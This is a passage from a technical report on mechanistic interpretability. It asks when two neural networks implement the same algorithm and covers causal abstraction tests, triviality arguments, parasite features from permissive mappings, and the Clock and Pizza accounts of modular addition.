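The same check gave the opposite result for BERT, an early transformer language model. Geiger, Wu and colleagues used a version trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word. For example, "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" entails "A man is talking to someone in a car". If the sentences contain a negation, the direction of entailment reverses. An algorithm with one variable for negation and another for whether the first word entails the second matched BERT with an accuracy of 1.00. But the researchers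 could split the coordinates for the second variable almost perfectly into one part for each word.

Swapping those coordinates moves both words and any relation between them, so the swap has the right effect whether or not the network has computed the relation at that point. Two networks could both score 1.00 for a variable like this even if one had already computed it and the other had only the inputs needed to compute it. A comparison of algorithms should distinguish these cases.

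Geiger, Wu and colleagues also applied the search to untrained networks with random weights, which answered at chance. The search could not raise the accuracy of the swaps in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was far larger than the 16-number input, because a large enough random layer gives the search many possibilities to try.

### From one network to two

To compare two networks, we apply the test to each. They share an algorithm A if A is an abstraction of both under the same class of permitted recodings. The networks can have different sizes and architectures, since each has its own rotation and groups.

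*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses a related idea to define equivalence. It groups the circuits that share an interpretation into a set, which it calls an implementation, and measures the distance between such sets, so equivalence is a matter of degree.

Real networks often match an algorithm only approximately. Suppose a network behaves like the circuit for two relations except on one input. We could write a second circuit with that exception built in, and strictly speaking the network implements that one. Geiger, Harding and Icard point out that the simpler circuit may still explain more, partly because it lets us describe the exceptional answer as a mistake.

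When two networks are compared, such errors can add up. If each network agrees with A on 95% of the same swaps, both may agree with A on only 90% of them. A would approximate both networks, but their exact algorithms, including each network's exceptions, could be different.

### Three ways to count to an even number

Even with perfect matches, whether two systems share an algorithm depends on which algorithm we ask about. In an example original to this report, the circuit for two relations, when given only 0s and 1s, outputs 1 exactly when an even number of its inputs are 1. It outputs 1 for 1, 0, 1, 0, which has two 1s, and 0 for 0, 1, 1, 1, which has three.

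The order of the inputs doesn't affect whether the number of 1s is even, so there are several ways to compute this function. Here are three that use only equality checks, with the values they produce for 1, 0, 1, 0. "Yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0.

| Procedure | First check | Second check | Final check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | Is A₁ equal to A₂? 0 | Is A₃ equal to A₄? 0 | Are the two results equal? 1 |
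| Chain 1, 2, 3, 4 | Is A₁ equal to A₂? 0 | Is that result equal to A₃? 0 | Is that result equal to A₄? 1 |
| Chain 1, 3, 2, 4 | Is A₁ equal to A₃? 1 | Is that result equal to A₂? 0 | Is that result equal to A₄? 1 |

The pairs procedure and the chain 1, 2, 3, 4 both begin by checking whether A₁ equals A₂. If we drop the second check from each, both reduce to the same causal model, which computes B₁ and then computes the output from B₁, A₃ and A₄. This model also predicts the effects of interventions correctly in both cases. If we force B₁ to the opposite value, the output flips in each procedure, whatever the other inputs are.

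The two chains begin with different checks, but their second checks always give the same result. It is 1 when an odd number of A₁, A₂ and A₃ are 1, whatever order a procedure takes them in. If we drop the first check from each chain, we again get identical models, with the running result for three inputs as the intermediate variable.

Under constructive abstraction, the pairs procedure and the chain 1, 3, 2, 4 share only their inputs and output. They have no intermediate variable in common, and combining intermediate variables doesn't produce one. The pairs procedure's intermediate variables stay the same if we flip both A₁ and A₂, or both A₃ and A₄. The chain's stay the same if we flip both A₁ and A₃, or A₄ alone. A variable computable from either procedure's intermediate variables would have to stay the same under all of these flips. Since we can combine them to flip any single input, that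 variable would have to be constant.

If "the same algorithm" means sharing some intermediate variable, the first chain is the same as both the pairs procedure and the second chain, but those two aren't the same as each other. Blass and colleagues found this failure of transitivity with quicksort and insertion sort, though their example used a long series of tiny changes. The problem goes away if we name the algorithm, because all systems that implement the model with B₁ have that model in common. These include the hand-built network, the pairs procedure and the first chain.

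To test whether two networks implement the same algorithm, we have to name the algorithm. If we ask only whether they share some algorithm, the answer is yes whenever they compute the same function, because we can drop every intermediate variable from both and keep a model that goes from inputs to output in one step. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues do something close to this with bubble sort, which sorts a list by repeatedly swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order. They first drop the individual comparisons, then combine each position's successive contents into one variable, and finally keep only the item that ends up there. The result describes a sorted list, and mergesort or quicksort would fit it equally well.

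A claim that a network implements an algorithm must also specify the inputs. The chains work only because the inputs are 0s and 1s. With shapes, the second step of either chain would have to compare a yes-or-no answer with a shape. Pairing the first object with the third can also give the wrong answer. For a triangle and a square followed by a triangle and a circle, the correct answer is yes, because neither the first two objects nor the last two match. Pairing the first with the third and the second with the fourth gives no, because only one of those pairs matches. The networks that Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained had to handle arbitrary objects, so these shortcuts would not have worked.

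## How permissive mappings make the test too easy to pass

A network may pass the causal abstraction test because it runs the algorithm, or because the researcher has picked a mapping under which almost anything would pass. Philosophers ran into this problem long before language models existed, when they asked what it takes for a physical object to run a program.

### Triviality arguments

An early answer was that an object runs a program if its states can be mapped to the program's states in the right order. Putnam proposed an account of this kind in 1967. Geiger, Harding and Icard recount that Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 attacked such accounts with *triviality arguments*, which conclude that nearly any object would run nearly any program if such accounts were right.

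A rock warming in the sun is 14.1 degrees at noon and warms by a tenth of a degree each minute until it reaches 14.4. A traffic light goes from red to green to amber and back to red. If we count both 14.1 and 14.4 as red, 14.2 as green and 14.3 as amber, the rock goes through the traffic light's states in the right order. "14.1 or 14.4" is an odd state, much like the "mammal state or octopus state" that Putnam had refused to let identity theorists use, but the early accounts didn't rule it out.

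David Chalmers responded in the 1990s with a stricter test. On his account, a program's state has several components, and each must correspond to its own part of the object. The parts must also affect one another as the components do. In a traffic light, resetting the timer changes which lamp comes on. The rock has no part that we could reset to the same effect, so it fails the test.

Constructive abstraction makes similar demands, but it is still vulnerable to triviality arguments because the researcher first recodes the network's activations.

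In a small example from Geiger, Harding and Icard, the circuit for two relations checks whether each pair of inputs matches and then compares the results. Their rival circuit has no separate check of the second pair. Its variable D₁ is 1 if the first pair matches, but nothing depends on D₁. D₂ is the final answer, computed in one step from all four inputs, and C copies D₂.

We can replace D₂ with a new variable that is 1 if D₁ and D₂ are equal and 0 otherwise. This variable gives the correct result for the second pair on every input. For the inputs 1, 0, 1, 0, for example, D₁ is 0 and D₂ is 1, so the new variable is 0. The recoding loses no information, because we can recover D₂ from D₁ and the new variable. It turns the rival circuit into the circuit for two relations.

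An intervention shows that the missing check comes from our recoding. To change the first result from 0 to 1 while keeping the second at 0, we have to set D₁ to 1 and D₂ to 0. C then becomes 0, as the circuit for two relations predicts. If we set only D₁, C stays at 1. The recoding supplies the new value of D₂, which nothing in the rival circuit would have produced.

### A theorem about unrestricted recodings

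Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved that this can happen in neural networks generally. Take a network that solves a task, and any algorithm that solves the same task. If we may recode each layer in any invertible way, then some recoding makes the network agree with the algorithm on every interchange intervention. The theorem has five assumptions:

- We can list the possible inputs one after another, even if the list never ends. This is true of texts and digital images.
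- Every layer keeps different inputs distinct, so no layer loses information about the input.
- At every layer, each possible answer has some pattern of activations that would lead the rest of the network to give that answer.
- The network has room for the algorithm, with a neuron for each variable in a suitable order and at least one spare neuron in each layer.
- The network always gives the right answer.

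Most of these conditions are easy to meet, at least approximately. Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove that even the second, which looks the most demanding, will almost certainly hold for a transformer with random weights, provided its numbers have unlimited precision.

To see why the theorem holds, go back to two pairs of inputs with values 0 and 1, and suppose that some layer of a network has different activations for all 16 inputs. Read each input as a binary number, so that 1, 0, 1, 0 is 10 and 1, 1, 1, 0 is 14. The construction then goes as follows:

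1. Recode the layer so that two of the new coordinates, u and v, each contain the number of the input. The base 1, 0, 1, 0 has u = 10 and v = 10, and the source 1, 1, 1, 0 has u = 14 and v = 14. Assign u to the variable "the first pair matches", whose value we can work out from the number.
2. Swap u, which gives u = 14 and v = 10. The network never produces this combination by itself, so we are still free to decide which activations it stands for.
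3. Work out what the algorithm would answer. The first pair matches in the source and the second doesn't match in the base, so the answer should be 0. Find activations from which the rest of the network answers 0, and let the combination stand for those.

We can treat all 240 mixed combinations this way. Each needs its own activation pattern for the recoding to be invertible, but a layer has infinitely many suitable patterns.

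Suppose we want the network to run the chain 1, 3, 2, 4 instead, which starts by checking whether the first input equals the third. These inputs are equal in both the base and the source, so the swap should leave the answer at 1. We let u = 14 and v = 10 stand for activations that lead to 1. The network is the same in both cases. The recoding is a table of the algorithm's answers, and Sutter, Minder and colleagues describe it as an extreme form of overfitting.

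A network that discards information can fall outside the theorem. In the hand-built network for two relations, the inputs 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 0, 0 both make every first-layer activation zero. The chain's first check gives 0 for one of these inputs and 1 for the other. No recoding can turn identical activations into different values, so the hand-built network doesn't run that chain. Unfortunately, trained networks seem to keep far more information than this.

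### What searches find in practice

The theorem proves that a suitable recoding exists, but not that anyone could find it. Sutter, Minder and colleagues searched for one using the same task of judging whether two relations are the same. They compared rotations with *non-linear* maps, which can bend and stretch a layer's activations in complicated ways. Their non-linear maps were small neural networks of a type that is always invertible.

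With rotations, the algorithm that checks both pairs did badly again in the last layer, which had seemed to show that the network had combined the two results by then. Non-linear maps matched the algorithm to every layer almost perfectly, so the separate results were apparently still recoverable in the last layer, though not by rotation. A high score from such a flexible map can't show whether the network still used those results.

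The same search reached over 80% interchange-intervention accuracy on a network with random weights, where an uninformative map would score about 50%. That network can't do the task, so the theorem's fifth assumption fails and the theorem doesn't apply. As training progressed, simpler maps gradually did better.

The results were starker for language models from the Pythia family, which had between 31 million and 410 million weights. The researchers tested them on indirect object identification, using sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". Their candidate algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named, and it answers with the other name.

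Only the models with 160 million and 410 million weights learned the task, but non-linear maps matched the algorithm to untrained models of every size with 100% accuracy. For the largest model, an eight-layer map was nearly perfect throughout training, although the model showed no skill at the task until about step 3,000. Maps with one or two layers became perfect later in training. The accuracy of rotations rose roughly in step with the model's performance and came close to perfect only once training had finished.

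One algorithm, which merely stores the first object, stayed near 50% with every kind of map in the task with two relations. Further experiments suggested that the non-linear map was too small, since the layers still seemed to encode the first object. Geiger, Harding and Icard stress how hard it was to find the maps that the theorem guarantees. That is fair for this algorithm, but maps for the others were easy to find, so we can't rely on the difficulty of finding maps to rule out bad ones.

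Sutter, Minder and colleagues call this problem the *non-linear representation dilemma*. If researchers allow only linear maps, such as rotations, they may miss an algorithm that the network runs in a non-linear code. For example, Geiger, Harding and Icard mention small networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, that store each symbol as a direction and its position in the sequence as a magnitude. If researchers allow any map, the test becomes worthless. Between these extremes, nobody has a principled way to decide how much extra complexity in the map a gain in accuracy justifies. Researchers faced the same difficulty in an earlier debate about *probes*, which are small models trained to read information off a network's activations, and never resolved it.

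The Pythia results do give some reason to prefer rotations, because a measure that improves as the model learns the task is more informative than one that is perfect from the start. Sutter, Minder and colleagues find this argument appealing but say they can't formalize it. They also found that rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that even a rotation can partly learn the task independently of the model.

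Another of their results suggests a better check, which is to test a map on sentences with names that weren't used to find it. When they did this with a non-linear map, its accuracy was low. The map had apparently learned facts about particular names, which it should not need if it had located a real variable.

### Many readings of one tiny network

Restricting the maps doesn't guarantee a single answer. Take the function XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Here is a small network that computes it, with four hidden neurons:

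s = max(0, x + y)

t = max(0, x + y − 1)

u = max(0, x − y)

v = max(0, y − x)

output = ½s − t + ½u + ½v

The network answers 1 if the output is above ¼.

| x, y | s, t, u, v | Full output | Output from s and t alone | Output from u and v alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| 1, 1 | 2, 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

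If we delete u and v, the network still gives the right answers, using the procedure "at least one, but not both". If we delete s and t instead, it still gives the right answers, but using a different procedure, "the first without the second, or the second without the first". A researcher who looks for the smallest circuit that reproduces the behaviour will find two of equal size.

Even a single neuron can be read in two ways. The value of s is 0, 1 or 2. If we count any value above 0 as "yes", s computes "at least one input is 1", and if we count only 2 as "yes", it computes "both inputs are 1". Either reading is consistent with the later computation in the full network, because u and v are enough to determine the answer.

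Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, measured how common this is. They trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their first example computed XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They considered only circuits made of ordinary neurons, without rotating the activations, and read each activation as 0 or 1.

Eighty-five circuits in the network computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each had 535.8 consistent readings as a series of logical steps, for a total of 45,543. A search in the opposite direction started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that matched them. It found 159 mappings with perfect interchange-intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

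The second search matters more here because deleting neurons is a fairly weak test. In the four-neuron network, take 0, 1 as the base and 0, 0 as the source. If the network runs "at least one, but not both", swapping s should change the answer to 0. But u and v still contribute ½, so the answer stays at 1. The procedure therefore passes only if we delete u and v. The two algorithms that Méloux and colleagues tried passed the interchange test in the intact network, so deleting neurons can't explain why they passed.

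The problem was worse in larger networks. When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of readings found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings found by starting from algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. Training one network to compute several functions at once reduced these numbers, but adding functions beyond about four did not reduce them further. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked.

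These totals exaggerate the problem for anyone who only wants to know which algorithm a network runs. Méloux and colleagues count one algorithm found in two places as two incompatible explanations, even though both explanations describe the same algorithm. It is more worrying that two different algorithms can both pass the test perfectly in the same network. Choosing the simpler one doesn't obviously help because, as the researchers point out, it would be strange to reject an entirely different explanation just because it has one extra node.

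One response, which Méloux and colleagues take seriously, is to accept several explanations and choose between them according to one's purpose. An engineer who wants to control a network's output can use any mapping that gives reliable control, even if another would have worked too. Physicists likewise have two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions.

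This position is reasonable for studying one network but less helpful for comparing two. If each network passes the test for dozens of algorithms, they may well both pass for some of the same ones, so a shared algorithm would be weak evidence that the networks work alike.

### Parasite features

Sutter, Yao and colleagues show that the test can still be too easy to pass under the natural compromise of allowing only linear maps. They start with an ordinary English language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects, so that "the key" takes "is" and "the keys" takes "are". They imagine adding a neuron that is −1 when the subject is masculine and +1 when it is feminine. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the enlarged model behaves exactly like the original.

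Now suppose that someone claims that the model uses the subject's *gender* to choose between "is" and "are". This is absurd, but a rotation can make it look true. Let g be the inert neuron's activation, and let n be the model's position along the direction that controls the verb, with positive values leading to "are" and negative values to "is". We might have these values:

- "The man next to the counter": g = −1, n = −0.5
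- "The woman next to the counter": g = 1, n = −0.5

Both sentences correctly lead to "is". Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives new coordinates proportional to n + g and n − g. For the man's sentence, the sum is −1.5 and the difference is 0.5. For the woman's sentence, the sum is 0.5. If we replace the man's sum with the woman's and keep his difference, we get g = 0 and n = 0.5, so the model continues with "are".

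The swap has turned a difference in gender into a change in the verb through a connection that exists only in the rotated coordinates, not in the model itself. Sutter, Yao and colleagues use the term *parasite feature* for this combination of a direction that distinguishes the inputs and an unrelated direction that steers the output. D₁ in the rival circuit for two relations was unused in much the same way until the recoding gave it a role.

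Even without a neuron added for the purpose, a real model has many directions that distinguish inputs and many that steer outputs. Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that an invertible linear map can join one direction of each kind whenever, relative to the distance the output has to move, the two classes of input are far enough apart and each class is compact enough. Rotations need stricter conditions because they can't stretch anything. If n had started at −3, our swap would have raised it only to −2, and the verb would have stayed singular. A general linear map could have magnified the change.

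The researchers then looked for parasite features in real models, using a rotation followed by a linear adjustment of just two coordinates. In a Pythia model with a billion weights, they found a map that used the subject's gender to push the verb towards singular or plural, and it worked considerably better than rotation alone. But in GPT2-medium, rotation alone did about as well, so rotations can also have this problem.

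The gender feature is implausible, and the model's ordinary behaviour refutes it, since the model doesn't write "the woman are". A permissive mapping is more likely to mislead us when the proposed algorithm is plausible and gives the right answers. For two-digit addition, the obvious candidate is the method taught at school, with a variable that records whether to carry the one. For example, 27 + 64 = 91 involves a carry and 18 + 11 = 29 does not. If the model uses this method and we swap "no carry" from the second sum into the first, it should answer 81.

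Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights gets over 99% of such sums right. Earlier researchers had failed to locate the carry with rotations. Sutter, Yao and colleagues succeeded with their slightly more flexible map, and a less careful team might have announced that the model carries the one. They give three reasons to think that the feature is a parasite:

- When they moved activations around in the two adjusted coordinates, one direction separated sums with a carry from sums without, and a perpendicular direction changed the answer. In a comparable search for a feature that the model really uses, the subject's number in ordinary agreement, the two directions could line up.
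- Removing both coordinates from the model lowered its accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%.
- They could use the same carry signal to change the answer by any amount from 1 to 9 instead of by 10, with at least 96.6% accuracy for each amount.

The last reason is the most convincing. No sensible method of addition adds 7 because there was a carry, so a search that finds this rule as readily as the correct one isn't evidence of which rule the model follows. The ablation is weaker evidence, because models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. The model might still have a carry variable in a form that linear maps can't isolate.

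In 2024, Makelov and colleagues described a related problem, "interpretability illusions", in which an intervention works through a normally dormant direction. Wu and colleagues replied that such an intervention isn't necessarily unfaithful to the network, and that it still lets us predict and control the output. They are right about control, but to identify which algorithm a network runs, we also need to know whether the pathway plays any part when nobody intervenes.

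### Prediction as a limit on mappings

Geiger, Harding and Icard are inclined to accept that a network implements an algorithm whenever some translation, even a very contrived one, makes the algorithm an abstraction of the network. On this view the theorem is useful, because it provides a way to control a network in the terms of any algorithm we like. But they think much more is required for the algorithm to *explain* the network.

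Their reason is that we almost never want to explain a fixed list of answers. Suppose a child can judge whether two shapes and two faces show the same relation. If we say that the child checks each pair and compares the results, we expect the child to be able to compare shapes with arrows too, as long as the child can tell an up arrow from a down arrow. If the child fails, we should conclude that the explanation was wrong, or at least too general. A contrived mapping gives us no basis for predicting new cases, because it has entries only for the cases used to construct it.

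Geiger, Harding and Icard therefore propose choosing mappings by how well they support predictions about new inputs and further training. This gives linear maps a modest advantage. A neuron starts by taking a weighted sum of its inputs, so later layers can easily use information in a linear form. They also cite evidence that variables located with linear maps help predict how models handle altered versions of a task. But they expect the appropriate restriction on mappings to vary with the kind of system and the task.

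This is the best available proposal. It deals well with the map that failed on new names, but not with every parasite feature. In a further experiment, Sutter, Yao and colleagues gave Llama short reviews such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding". They found a map that used the topic, entertainment or food, to steer the model's verdict towards "positive" or "negative". They then tested the map on nouns and adjectives that they had left out of the search. When the two sentences had different topics, the swap still raised the probability of the intended verdict, relative to the other verdict, by a factor of about 37.

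The map worked on new words because the model also distinguishes entertainment from food for those words. This doesn't show that the model judges reviews by their topic. The test of prediction should be how the model behaves without intervention. If topic determined the verdict, the model would call a wonderful breakfast bad, and we could check whether it does. This check is harder for the carry, because the school method and its alternatives all predict the correct sum. The useful cases there would be the model's mistakes, or inputs on which the candidate methods give different answers.

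### Recoding and grain

Coarsening the description makes two mechanisms count as the same, but it also makes that shared description less informative, and a critic can point to what we left out.

Allowing any mapping makes different mechanisms count as the same algorithm without removing detail from the description. The pairs procedure and the chain 1, 3, 2, 4 have no intermediate variable in common, but with unrestricted recodings, a network that meets the theorem's assumptions runs every step of both. We could make the algorithm as detailed as we liked, up to the size of the network, and two networks that had learned the same task would still share it. This would show only that both networks solve the task and keep track of their inputs.

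Some of the results involve both freedoms, the choice of grain and the choice of recoding. Reading the neuron s as "at least one" or as "both" is a choice of grain, because each reading merges three values into two. Turning gender into verb number is purely a choice of recoding. The network's outputs don't determine either of the researcher's choices.

Besides matching the grain of the two descriptions, as Bechtel and Mundale recommended, anyone who compares two networks therefore has to say which recodings are allowed and apply the same limit to both. It also helps to run the same search on an untrained copy of each network and on a rival algorithm that solves the same task. An accuracy of 95% is much stronger evidence if the untrained copy scores 50% than if it scores 90%.

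## Modular addition: one algorithm or several?

Whether Models A and B run one algorithm or two depends on exactly what the Clock and the Pizza are, so it helps to trace how each computes a sum.

### How the Clock and the Pizza add

Both procedures begin by putting the numbers on a circle. On a dial of 12, the number t sits at an angle of 30t degrees, which puts 6 at 180 degrees and 8 at 240. The network stores each number as two coordinates:

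position of t = (cos wt, sin wt)

Here w is the angle from one number to the next, 30 degrees in this example. On a dial of n numbers, w can be 360k/n degrees, where k is any whole number from 1 to n − 1. Researchers call k the *frequency*. With k = 1 the numbers go round in their usual order, and with a larger k the jump from each number to the next is bigger.

To add 8 and 6, the Clock takes these steps:

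1. Look up the two positions, (−0.5, −0.87) and (−1, 0).
2. Multiply their coordinates in the combinations that add two angles. The new first coordinate is cos 8w × cos 6w − sin 8w × sin 6w = 0.5, and the new second coordinate is sin 8w × cos 6w + cos 8w × sin 6w = 0.87. This is the point at 60 degrees.
3. Compare that point with the position of every candidate answer. The number 2 sits at exactly 60 degrees, so it gets the highest logit.

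The Pizza starts from the same positions but never multiplies them:

1. Look up the two positions.
2. Average them, which gives (−0.75, −0.43). This point is inside the circle, at an angle of 210 degrees and a distance of 0.87 from the centre.
3. Find the slice that the point falls in. Its angle is halfway between 180 and 240, so doubling it gives the sum of the two angles. That is 420 degrees, or a full turn plus 60, which again points to 2.

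Each answer has two slices, on opposite sides of the circle. For example, 1 + 1 is also 2, and its average is at 30 degrees, directly across from 210. The network therefore has to treat opposite points alike, which it can do with absolute values. Zhong and colleagues give a simple recipe that turns an average with coordinates (x, y) into the point (|x| − |y|, (|x + y| − |x − y|) ÷ √2). For 8 and 6, this point is (0.32, 0.61), at about 63 degrees, and the nearest number is still 2. Trained networks use more complicated combinations of the same kind. ReLU neurons can compute these combinations easily because |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x).

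In idealized form, the logits for a candidate answer c are:

Clock: cos w(a + b − c)

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos w(a + b − c)

The extra factor in the Pizza is the average's distance from the centre, which depends only on how far apart the two inputs are.

| Sum on a dial of 12 | Correct answer | Clock's logit for it | Pizza's logit for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 + 7 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 + 6 | 2 | 1 | 0.87 |
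| 1 + 7 | 8 | 1 | 0 |

The numbers 1 and 7 are opposite each other on the circle, so their average is its centre. The average of 2 and 8 is also the centre, although the first pair sums to 8 and the second to 10. A Pizza with only one circle therefore gives every candidate a logit of 0 for both sums and cannot identify the correct answer to either.

On a dial of 59, many pairs of numbers are nearly opposite, though none are exactly so. Networks handle these pairs by using several circles with different frequencies. Model A's three main circles have frequencies 17, 3 and 44. For two numbers that are 10 apart, the extra factor is 0.93, 0.03 and 0.13 on these circles respectively, so one circle can determine a sum that the others can't. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in Model A's embeddings, it got 32.8% of sums right, and with three it got 91.4%. Adding three more circles, which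 mainly help with nearly opposite pairs, raised this to 100%. Model B got every sum right with only three circles.

### The 2023 case for two algorithms

Zhong and colleagues looked for measurable differences between the two procedures. One is how a logit responds to a small change in either input's embedding. If a network starts by averaging the embeddings, the same small change to either one has the same effect on the logit. If it multiplies them, the effect of changing one depends on the value of the other. Zhong and colleagues called the similarity of the two effects *gradient symmetricity* and measured it at 99.37% for Model A and 33.36% for Model B.

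Their other measure, *distance irrelevance*, is the variation in the correct answer's logit among input pairs that are equally far apart, divided by the variation among all pairs. It is 0 if distance fully determines the logit and close to 1 if distance hardly matters. Model A scored 0.17 and Model B scored 0.85.

They also fitted both formulas to Model A's logits, one circle at a time. The Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance, which is good evidence that Model A has the Pizza's pattern. The Clock formula explained 75%, which is less surprising than it looks because the formulas share their main term. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) generated artificial logits from the Pizza formula and found that the Clock formula explained 81% of their variance. Both of the percentages for the real logits describe Model A, so they are no evidence about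 Model B.

Zhong and colleagues also mixed constant attention with ordinary attention in different proportions and trained many networks with each mix. As the share of ordinary attention rose, the measures moved from Pizza-like to Clock-like values at a fairly clear boundary, which was at a higher share in wider networks. Some networks fell in between, perhaps because they used some of their circles as the Pizza does and others as the Clock does.

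The labels "Clock" and "Pizza" apply only to networks that put the numbers on circles, which limits what this work can prove. Just 34% of the one-layer transformers passed the test for that, as did between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. The rest arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and nobody has worked out in comparable detail how those networks add.

The other limit is in the definition of the Pizza. Zhong and colleagues define it by its pattern of logits rather than by the circuit that produces them. Their reason is a piece of trigonometry:

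cos wa + cos wb = 2 × cos(w(a − b)/2) × cos(w(a + b)/2)

The sines behave the same way, so any network that begins by adding the two embeddings gets a factor that depends on the distance between the inputs, whatever it does next. The Pizza pattern is therefore a fair sign that a network adds first. But its absence doesn't prove that a network multiplies, which is what makes the Clock a different procedure.

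### A disc in both networks

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues examined the first layer of neurons after attention, where the two procedures should differ. The values arriving there should trace a circle, with one position for each answer, if the network runs the Clock, and fill a disc if it runs the Pizza.

They downloaded one trained Pizza network and one trained Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had released, grouped the neurons by frequency, and recorded the inputs to each group for all 3,481 pairs of numbers. In both networks, two coordinates accounted for more than 99% of the variation, and the points filled a disc. The neurons in the supposed Clock were receiving something very similar to the Pizza's average.

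For comparison, they trained networks without attention. Networks that received the sum of the two embeddings also produced a disc. Networks that received the embeddings side by side, or *concatenated*, needed four coordinates and produced a torus, the surface of a doughnut. A torus keeps the two numbers separate because one input determines the position around the ring and the other determines the position around the tube. The pairs (1, 7) and (2, 8) land on the same point of a disc but on different points of a torus.

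The explanation is in the neurons. Nearly all of those in the first layer respond to a wave in a plus a wave in b:

neuron's input = cos(wa + p) + cos(wb + q)

The *phases* p and q determine where each wave peaks. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues prove that a group of such neurons produces a disc if p equals q in every neuron, and a torus if the two phases vary independently. They also say that the Clock's circle can't arise under these conditions, and conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't occur naturally. That conclusion depends on their measurements of real neurons, because the proof assumes that each neuron adds a wave in a to a wave in b, and such a neuron doesn't receive the Clock's product.

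To collect the phases on a larger scale, they recorded which pair of inputs activated each neuron most. If a neuron's two phases are equal, that pair lies on the diagonal, where a = b. They then compared architectures using maximum mean discrepancy, which is 0 for identical distributions. Between constant and ordinary attention, it was 0.0237 according to the figure caption, or 0.0338 according to a table in the appendix. Between networks with summed inputs and networks with concatenated inputs, it was 0.2889. The two attention designs therefore have very similar phases, although the samples were large enough to show that the small difference is real.

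These results probably come from 2,812 networks. Two appendices give 703 for each of the four architectures. One sentence in the main text reads as if 703 were the total, but the appendices are more explicit.

### How one kind of neuron produces both patterns

A short calculation shows how closely the two logit formulas are related. Take many neurons of the kind just described, all with the same frequency. Each applies the max(0, …) rule to its input, and its output weight for candidate c is cos(wc + p + q). Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, found that trained networks without attention follow this rule for the phases almost exactly. Averaged over the possible phases, each neuron adds the following to the logit:

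If p = q: 0.21 × |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos w(a + b − c)

If p and q are independent: 0.14 × cos w(a + b − c)

Equal phases give the Pizza formula. Independent phases replace the distance factor with its average, which is about 0.64 for every pair of inputs, and this gives the Clock formula. The neurons do the same thing in both cases, and none multiplies one input by the other. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a network built with independent phases adds correctly with a probability that approaches 1 as the network gets wider.

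This changes how the 2023 measures should be interpreted, because a network can have the Clock's logits without carrying out the Clock's second step. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that networks with summed inputs and networks with concatenated inputs were at opposite extremes on both measures, while the two attention designs fell between them and overlapped each other. They infer that the measures detect whether neurons have equal phases. That seems right, and it means that Pizza-like and Clock-like logits are the ends of a range.

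### What the disc doesn't explain

The two attention designs still differ more than the phrase "the same algorithm" suggests. When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recalculated gradient symmetricity over every combination of inputs and answers, the discrepancy between constant and ordinary attention was 0.78, which they class as a very strong difference. For distance irrelevance it was 0.21. They nevertheless describe the two designs as very close on all measures. A better argument for their view is that the designs' results overlap, so neither measure is a reliable way to identify an individual network's design. Their view is also supported by the fact that, on gradient symmetricity, networks with constant attention were further from simple summing networks (1.27) than from networks with ordinary attention.

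An older result is harder to reconcile with the disc. When Zhong and colleagues left Model A with a single circle, its accuracy fell to zero for pairs of inputs at certain distances from each other. Model B's accuracy did not depend on distance, but a network that uses only the disc should fail on nearly opposite pairs, because their averages are close to the centre.

An appendix by Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues contains a possible explanation. In networks with ordinary attention, some first-layer neurons also carry a wave in a + b, which the Clock's multiplication would supply. They regard this effect as weak, and it is weak in terms of variance, but a weak signal can determine the answer when the main one vanishes. Suppose a network's logits on a dial of 12 are 95% Pizza and 5% Clock. For 1 + 7, the Pizza part gives every candidate 0. The Clock part gives 0.05 to the correct answer, 8,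 and 0.04 to its neighbours, so the network still gets the sum right.

A researcher could test this by removing the a + b waves from Model B and checking whether the model starts to fail on nearly opposite pairs. If it does, Model B would be best described as a mixture that uses averaging for most pairs and multiplication where averaging fails. If nothing changes, the case that Model B was never a Clock becomes much stronger.

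### The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken and colleagues argue for one algorithm in a different way. They describe every network as carrying out an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets us replace one addition modulo a large number with several additions modulo smaller numbers.

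To add 8 and 6 on a 12-hour clock, we can use remainders. Dividing 8 and 6 by 3 leaves remainders of 2 and 0, so the answer must leave 2, which makes it 2, 5, 8 or 11. Dividing them by 4 leaves 0 and 2, so the answer must leave 2, which makes it 2, 6 or 10. Only 2 is on both lists, so it is the answer. Mathematicians call each list a *coset*.

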